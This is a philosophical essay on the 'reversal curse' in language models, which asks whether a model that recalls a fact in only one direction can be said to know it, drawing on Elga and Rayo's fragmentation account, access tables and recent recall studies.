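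In a 2023 blog post, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, wrote that the result confirmed an argument from his 2001 book, that networks without explicit variables cannot freely extend a general relationship beyond their training examples. He calls such networks "pointillistic" because their answers depend so much on the details of the question. Yet he describes the failing system as one that *knows* Tom is Mary Lee's son and can't work out that she is his mother. (GPT-4 could in fact name Tom's mother but had difficulty naming Mary Lee's son.) Marcus is therefore criticizing the system's reasoning, and he accepts that it has the knowledge that the argument from one-way recall says it lacks.

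One commenter on the post did deny it, claiming that language models retain no facts, whether from training or from a prompt. This claim is stronger than the argument needs. It would apply equally to a model that could answer in both directions, so the reversal experiments would be irrelevant to it.

The argument also bears on whether language models have beliefs. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), the easiest way to show that they do is to start from what they know. A model can name the capital of France, so it seems to know that Paris is the capital, and whoever knows something believes it. If one-way recall ruled out knowledge, this reasoning couldn't show that a model believes a fact it learned in only one order. The model might still believe the fact, since belief doesn't require knowledge.

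### Whether both sentences state one fact

"A is B" and "B is A" state the same fact only if "is" means "is the same person or thing as". "Socrates is a man", for example, can't be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* warns that a test which only swaps A and B may measure *over-reversal*, the tendency to reverse statements that can't validly be reversed. The Daphne Barrington example avoids this problem because we have assumed that she alone directed *A Journey Through Time*.

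The Roman orator Cicero was also called Tully. Tom, who has never heard this, may believe that Tully denounced Catiline without believing that Cicero did. Many philosophers would say that Tom thinks of one man under two *modes of presentation*. Perhaps the Barrington model similarly grasps a fact in one way and not in another.

The comparison isn't exact, because both Barrington sentences contain the same name and description, and only the questions differ. "Who is Daphne Barrington?" supplies her name and asks for the description, while "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" does the reverse. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, suggest that a proposition under a mode of presentation can be understood as a pair consisting of the proposition and a condition in which someone might have access to it. On this understanding, the objection is that there is one fact,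 but a person may be able to reach it from one starting point and not from another. It is therefore an objection to the claim that knowers can use a fact from either side.

If the two sentences state different facts, as someone could still insist, then failing the reverse query would show only that the model doesn't know the second fact. It could still know the first, just as Tom knows something about Tully.

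### People who know a fact but cannot find it

Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". "Dreamt" does. People who need a while to think of it knew how to spell it all along, and if told the answer, they might have said they knew that already. On Elga and Rayo's account, these people had the information but could not immediately use it to answer the question.

Another of their examples is even closer to the reversal curse. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans and says he knows this, but can't answer.

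Before telephone numbers were searchable online, hackers prized "reverse phone books", which list the entries of an ordinary phone book by number. Memory for spelling has no such second index, so a person who knew 30,000 words and checked one per second would need more than eight hours to search them all for words containing "mt".

A defender of the argument can dismiss Jack's case as a lapse, since the name is on the tip of his tongue and he would probably recognise it. The "dreamt" case is harder to dismiss, because most people cannot readily list words by their last letters, and this is a lasting limit on how they can search their memory. Nobody concludes from it that they don't know how to spell "dreamt".

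The defender could reply that "Which word ends in 'mt'?" is an odd question that people have had no reason to prepare for, while "Who directed this film?" is an ordinary one. This is a fair point, and it explains why the model's failure is so surprising and why it would matter to anyone using the model to look up directors. But it also changes the premise: knowing a fact would now require only that someone can answer the *usual* questions about it, and which questions are usual depends on what people want to know.

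Marcus rejects comparisons with human memory altogether. He writes that nobody would want a calculator to be slow and inaccurate at hard multiplications just because people are, and that computers should make the best use of the information they have. That is a reasonable demand to make of a machine, but it isn't a condition for knowledge, since people who don't meet it still know many things. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) similarly argues that many strict definitions of belief would exclude beliefs that real people hold.

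*Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, a blog post from October 2023, gives an everyday example of one-way recall: its author can often picture a face when given the name, but has trouble recalling the name when shown the face. In experiments, however, people who have studied a pair of words can usually recall either word from the other. The premise is therefore a good rough description of people, but the exceptions count against treating it as a requirement for knowledge.

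Some researchers do treat it as a requirement. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* defines a model as knowing a fact only if it can answer four questions about it, two *direct* and two *reverse*, each pair in different wordings. A direct question asks for whichever of the two things comes second in a Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. The model answers each question eight times, and its grade is

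grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Answers that are only partly right, or that can't be judged, don't count. The model must score above 0.5 on every question. Suppose it gets 8 and 7 out of 8 on the two direct questions, and 5 and 3 out of 8 on the two reverse ones. The last score is only 0.375, so by this definition the model doesn't know the fact. The definition is useful for measuring how reliable a model is. But Jack would fail it too, so it can't support the claim that anyone who knows a fact in the ordinary sense can always recall it in both directions.

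### What models can do from the other side

The claim that a model cannot use a fact in reverse is too strong, because the same models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Defenders of the claim will reply that this is like an open-book exam and shows nothing about what the models know. They are right, but the success still rules out the explanation that the models don't understand what "is" means or how to reverse it. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* concludes that the models reason over what is in the context, and that the reversal curse affects only how they look things up in their weights.

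Models are also much better at recognising an answer than at producing it. Lin and colleagues take their multiple-choice results as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot understand the equivalence between A and B. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* extends this finding to 13 newer models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It tests them on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The models were worse at producing answers to reverse questions than to direct ones, but no worse at picking them from four options.

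The defender can reply that choosing between names needs only the forward link. Written reasoning may also need only that link. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, with especially large gains for reverse questions. A model could answer a reverse question by listing bands from Manchester and recalling the first gig of each.

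As with the celebrities, the order in which the models learned these facts is uncertain. The study takes the order from one Wikipedia article, and other texts may well name the club before the band.

The premise therefore needs to be narrowed to the claim that a model trained only on "A is B" cannot *immediately produce* A when the question supplies only B. The experiments support this well. But the argument then stays valid only if the claim about knowledge changes in the same way, so that anyone who knows a fact can immediately produce either side of it from the other. People who take a minute to think of "dreamt" are a counterexample to that claim.

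### A look-up that starts from a person

There is good evidence that the failure isn't a passing lapse. It persisted across model sizes and training settings, and Berglund and colleagues found no sign that the correct name had become more probable than a random one. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* attributes GPT-4's failure to how rarely texts mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer. This may explain part of the result for celebrities, but not the result for invented people, whose names and descriptions appeared in the same training sentences.

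So the look-up does seem to run one way, but it doesn't follow that the model has only an association between strings. A reader of the linguistics blog Language Log compared the reversal curse to a scene in Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*. A recording tells a sleeping boy that the Nile is the longest river in Africa. In the morning he can recite the sentence if given its first words, but he can't say which river in Africa is the longest, even when he has just said the sentence aloud.

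Huxley's boy has only a string association. Language models differ from him in ways relevant to this argument. They can answer a reverse question once the statement is in their context, which he can't do even just after saying the words. Their recall of a familiar subject starts from an enriched representation of that subject, and they can sometimes use a recalled fact as a step towards another answer, as in the experiment with the programming language Scala.

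A sceptic could accept this but question the representation itself. If Wang and Sun are right that reading and producing a name can involve unrelated representations, the Barrington model's look-up starts from something narrower than a concept of Barrington. This is the sceptic's best reply, but we can't tell from the reverse query alone whether it is true.

Calling the process "just a look-up" also proves little. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against a *redescription fallacy*, in which someone infers that a model can only predict tokens because its developers trained it to predict them. We can't tell what a system has learned to do just from what it was trained to do. Similarly, we can't tell whether an answer is knowledge just from the fact that the model looked it up in memory. Millière and Buckner add that language models aren't literally like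 Blockhead, the imaginary machine that stores all its replies in a table, since they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

They also apply a distinction from cognitive science between *performance*, which is what a system does on a task, and *competence*, the underlying ability. A system can have the competence and still fail a task for an unrelated reason. Whether the direction of a question counts as an unrelated reason depends on which competence is at issue. If it is the ability to name a film's director, the reverse query tests that ability, and the Barrington model lacks it. If it is having the information that Barrington directed the film, the query also tests the ability to search from the film's title, so the model may fail because it lacks either the information or that ability.

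### Three explanations of a failed reverse query

When the Barrington model fails to name the film's director, the cause may be any of the following:

- *Absent information*: Nothing in the weights connects Barrington with the film, in either direction.
- *Failed retrieval*: The weights contain a link from the film to Barrington, but the question doesn't bring it out.
- *Missing inference*: The weights contain only the link from Barrington to the film, and the model doesn't work out the reverse, either in training or when asked.

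These explanations predict different results on other tests, as the table shows.

| Test | Absent information | Failed retrieval | Missing inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what Barrington directed | Fails | Usually succeeds | Succeeds |
| Mention the film and compare the probability of her name with that of other names | No difference | Her name may be more probable | No difference |
| Add more context about the film without naming her | Doesn't help | May bring out her name | Rarely helps |
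| Let the model write out its reasoning | Doesn't help | May help | Helps if her name comes up as a candidate |
| Train the model on the reverse statement | It learns as slowly as a new fact | It learns faster than a new fact | It may learn no faster than a new fact |

The last test resembles the one that revealed a faint trace of reverse links in baboons. Comparing probabilities is probably the most informative, because it can detect a link too weak to produce the right answer.

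For invented facts, the evidence suggests that the models fail to infer the reverse statement from the forward one. They succeed in the forward direction, so the information is not absent. When queried in reverse, they give the correct name no higher probability than a random one, which counts against failed retrieval. Ma and colleagues proved that in a one-layer model trained only on forward facts, the correct answer to a reverse query gets exactly the same score as every wrong candidate. Their theorem makes simplifying assumptions, but its prediction is very close to what Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3.

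They also note that language models learn to predict what people would write, so a model might have inferred the reverse statement and still not produce it. Lin and colleagues likewise consider that a model may avoid answers that people are unlikely to write. This seems unlikely to explain the failures on invented people, because the training data gave other facts in both orders, which showed that both were normal. A model that had inferred the reverse statement would also have to lower the correct name's probability to almost exactly that of the other names.

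For facts about the real world, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* favors failed retrieval over missing storage as the explanation. In the title, empty shelves stand for facts that a model never stored, and lost keys for facts it stored but can't reach. To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, about 116 words on average, and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. Success on either task counts as evidence of storage. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they did not meet the standard for knowing 25–33% of them.

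The diagnosis is convincing for obscure facts. The share of facts that the leading models had stored was only a few percentage points lower for obscure facts than for popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. More context helped the models recall facts they had stored.

It is less convincing for reverse questions. The storage test gives the model the subject and asks for the object, so it is a forward query. A model that had stored only "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" would pass it but fail when asked who first played there, as we would expect if it were missing an inference. To show failed retrieval, the researchers would need a context in which the model, given the Boardwalk, produced "Oasis" without first considering the band and checking where it had played.

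Neither failed retrieval nor a missing inference settles whether the model knows the fact. Jack fails to retrieve the name of the person who lives in 23-H, but it is natural to say that he knows who lives there. People also don't store everything that follows from what they know. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's analogy of a customer who orders a book and may care only that it arrives quickly, not whether the seller had it in stock or printed it on demand. A person who has learned "Barrington directed the film" may similarly produce the director's name on demand without having stored the reverse statement. So the lack of a reverse entry counts against the model less than its inability to produce the answer quickly without one.

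Berglund and colleagues also describe this as a failure of learning. Texts that contain "A is B" often contain "B is A" too, because people vary the order of their sentences. A good learner would notice this pattern and, after reading one version of a fact, expect the other to be more likely, but the models in their experiment did not. This is a weakness, but a learner can be bad at anticipating new sentences and still know what it has learned.

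### A model with two entries

Suppose developers repair the Barrington model so that it can name the film when given her name, and name her when given the film, and that it does this from two separate entries, as Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded about their repaired models. The original argument no longer applies, because the model can use the fact in either direction.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks the unrepaired model had only an association, because the repair merely added a second one. If two associations amount to knowledge, then knowing this fact is just having associations, and the unrepaired model lacked only one of them. If they don't, then failing the reverse query was not why the model lacked knowledge, and the reversal curse was not the real reason for denying that it knew the fact.

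Interpretationists and representationalists may disagree about the repaired model. Its behaviour fits the belief that Barrington directed the film, so an interpretationist has good reason to attribute that belief. Elga and Rayo would describe it the same way as a model with a single entry, because they deliberately leave internal machinery out of their account. In their example, two drinkers of different alien species can have the same information available under the same conditions even if their minds work completely differently.

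A representationalist has to ask which inner state has the content *that Barrington directed the film*. Goldstein and Levinstein, for instance, discuss the case for attitudes in language models far more in terms of inner representations than in terms of tendencies to act. One answer is that each entry has this content, so the model represents the fact twice. Another is that each entry represents only what to produce after a certain cue, and no state represents the fact itself.

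Storing a fact as two entries, one for each direction, doesn't seem enough to rule out a belief. The results from students who learned word pairs also fit two separate links, and owning both an ordinary phone book and a reverse one doesn't reduce the information in a library. Coda-Forno and colleagues expected only that, if there were one underlying fact, its forward and reverse versions would be more closely connected than two unrelated facts. They didn't require the two versions to have identical representations.

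The lack of a connection would matter most if the fact changed. When someone gets a new phone number, the publisher has to correct both books, and if it corrects only one, they disagree. Suppose developers train the repaired model to say that Barrington composed a symphony and had nothing to do with the film. The model would give the new answer when asked about her, but it might still name her when asked who directed the film. It is an open question whether this would happen in a given model, but ROME shows that a change to the weights can alter one direction and leave the other as it was.

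Experimenters could teach the repaired model a correction in one direction and ask for it in the other. The result would matter to both camps. *Are language models rational?* points out that not every inner representation is a belief, and that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. If new evidence corrects one entry and leaves the other unchanged, it is hard to regard the two as a single belief held to that standard. An interpretationist would also see a conflict, because the model's answers after retraining would no longer fit one coherent set of beliefs. The two views therefore disagree about the repaired model mainly while its information stays the same.

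### Knowledge relative to a question

A natural compromise is to say that the Barrington model knows the fact relative to some questions but not others. Elga and Rayo would describe its state with an *access table*, which lists the information available under each condition. The following table is based on the experiments with similar models.

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Asked who Daphne Barrington is | She directed *A Journey Through Time* |
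| Asked who directed the film | Nothing relevant |
| Asked to choose its director from four names | Usually, that Barrington directed it |
| Asked who directed it, with the statement in the prompt | Barrington directed it |

Elga and Rayo think that some relativity of this kind is unavoidable, because Jack can answer only one of the two questions about Beatrice Ogden. We would expect him to answer both if he simply believed that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, and neither if he simply didn't.

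Saying that a witness half believes the man had a beard is also not enough. In the argument's example, one witness picks bearded men out of line-ups but describes a beardless man to a sketch artist, and another does the reverse. "Confused about the beard" describes both witnesses equally well, so it misses the difference between them. The same is true of two models, one that learned about Barrington with her name first and one that learned with the description first. Each has half of the ability, but they fail on opposite questions.

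One objection is that making knowledge relative to conditions makes it too easy to claim. If every question had its own row, a table could be used to excuse any mistake, and would only list what the model happened to do. Elga and Rayo accept that a useful table needs conditions fine enough to predict behaviour and broad enough to describe it systematically. The reversal curse does well by this standard, because the single condition "asked for a name from a description" predicts failure for all the facts that appeared in training with the name first, including facts nobody has tested.

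It is harder to decide from the table whether the model knows who directed the film. David Lewis tentatively proposed in 1996 that a person whose mind is divided into compartments knows something if any one compartment knows it. By that rule, the Barrington model could know the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* requires success on every question, and by that rule the model doesn't know it. Elga and Rayo reject the analogous rule for belief, that access in any one row is enough. They prefer a dispositional test like Schwitzgebel's, which places the Barrington model somewhere between believing the fact and not believing it.

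The choice may reasonably depend on what someone wants to know. Someone who wants a short biography of Barrington can rely on the model, but someone who has just watched the film and wants the director's name can't. A table of what the model can answer is more useful to both of them than a judgment about whether it knows the fact.

But an access table can't show on its own that the model has knowledge of any kind. A table for Huxley's boy would look much like the one for the Barrington model, since he can complete "The Nile is the" but can't answer "Which river in Africa is the longest?" Elga and Rayo use such tables to predict the behaviour of agents who use information to pursue their goals, whereas the boy only recites. An experimenter needs the tests of rewording, combination and revision to tell the two cases apart.
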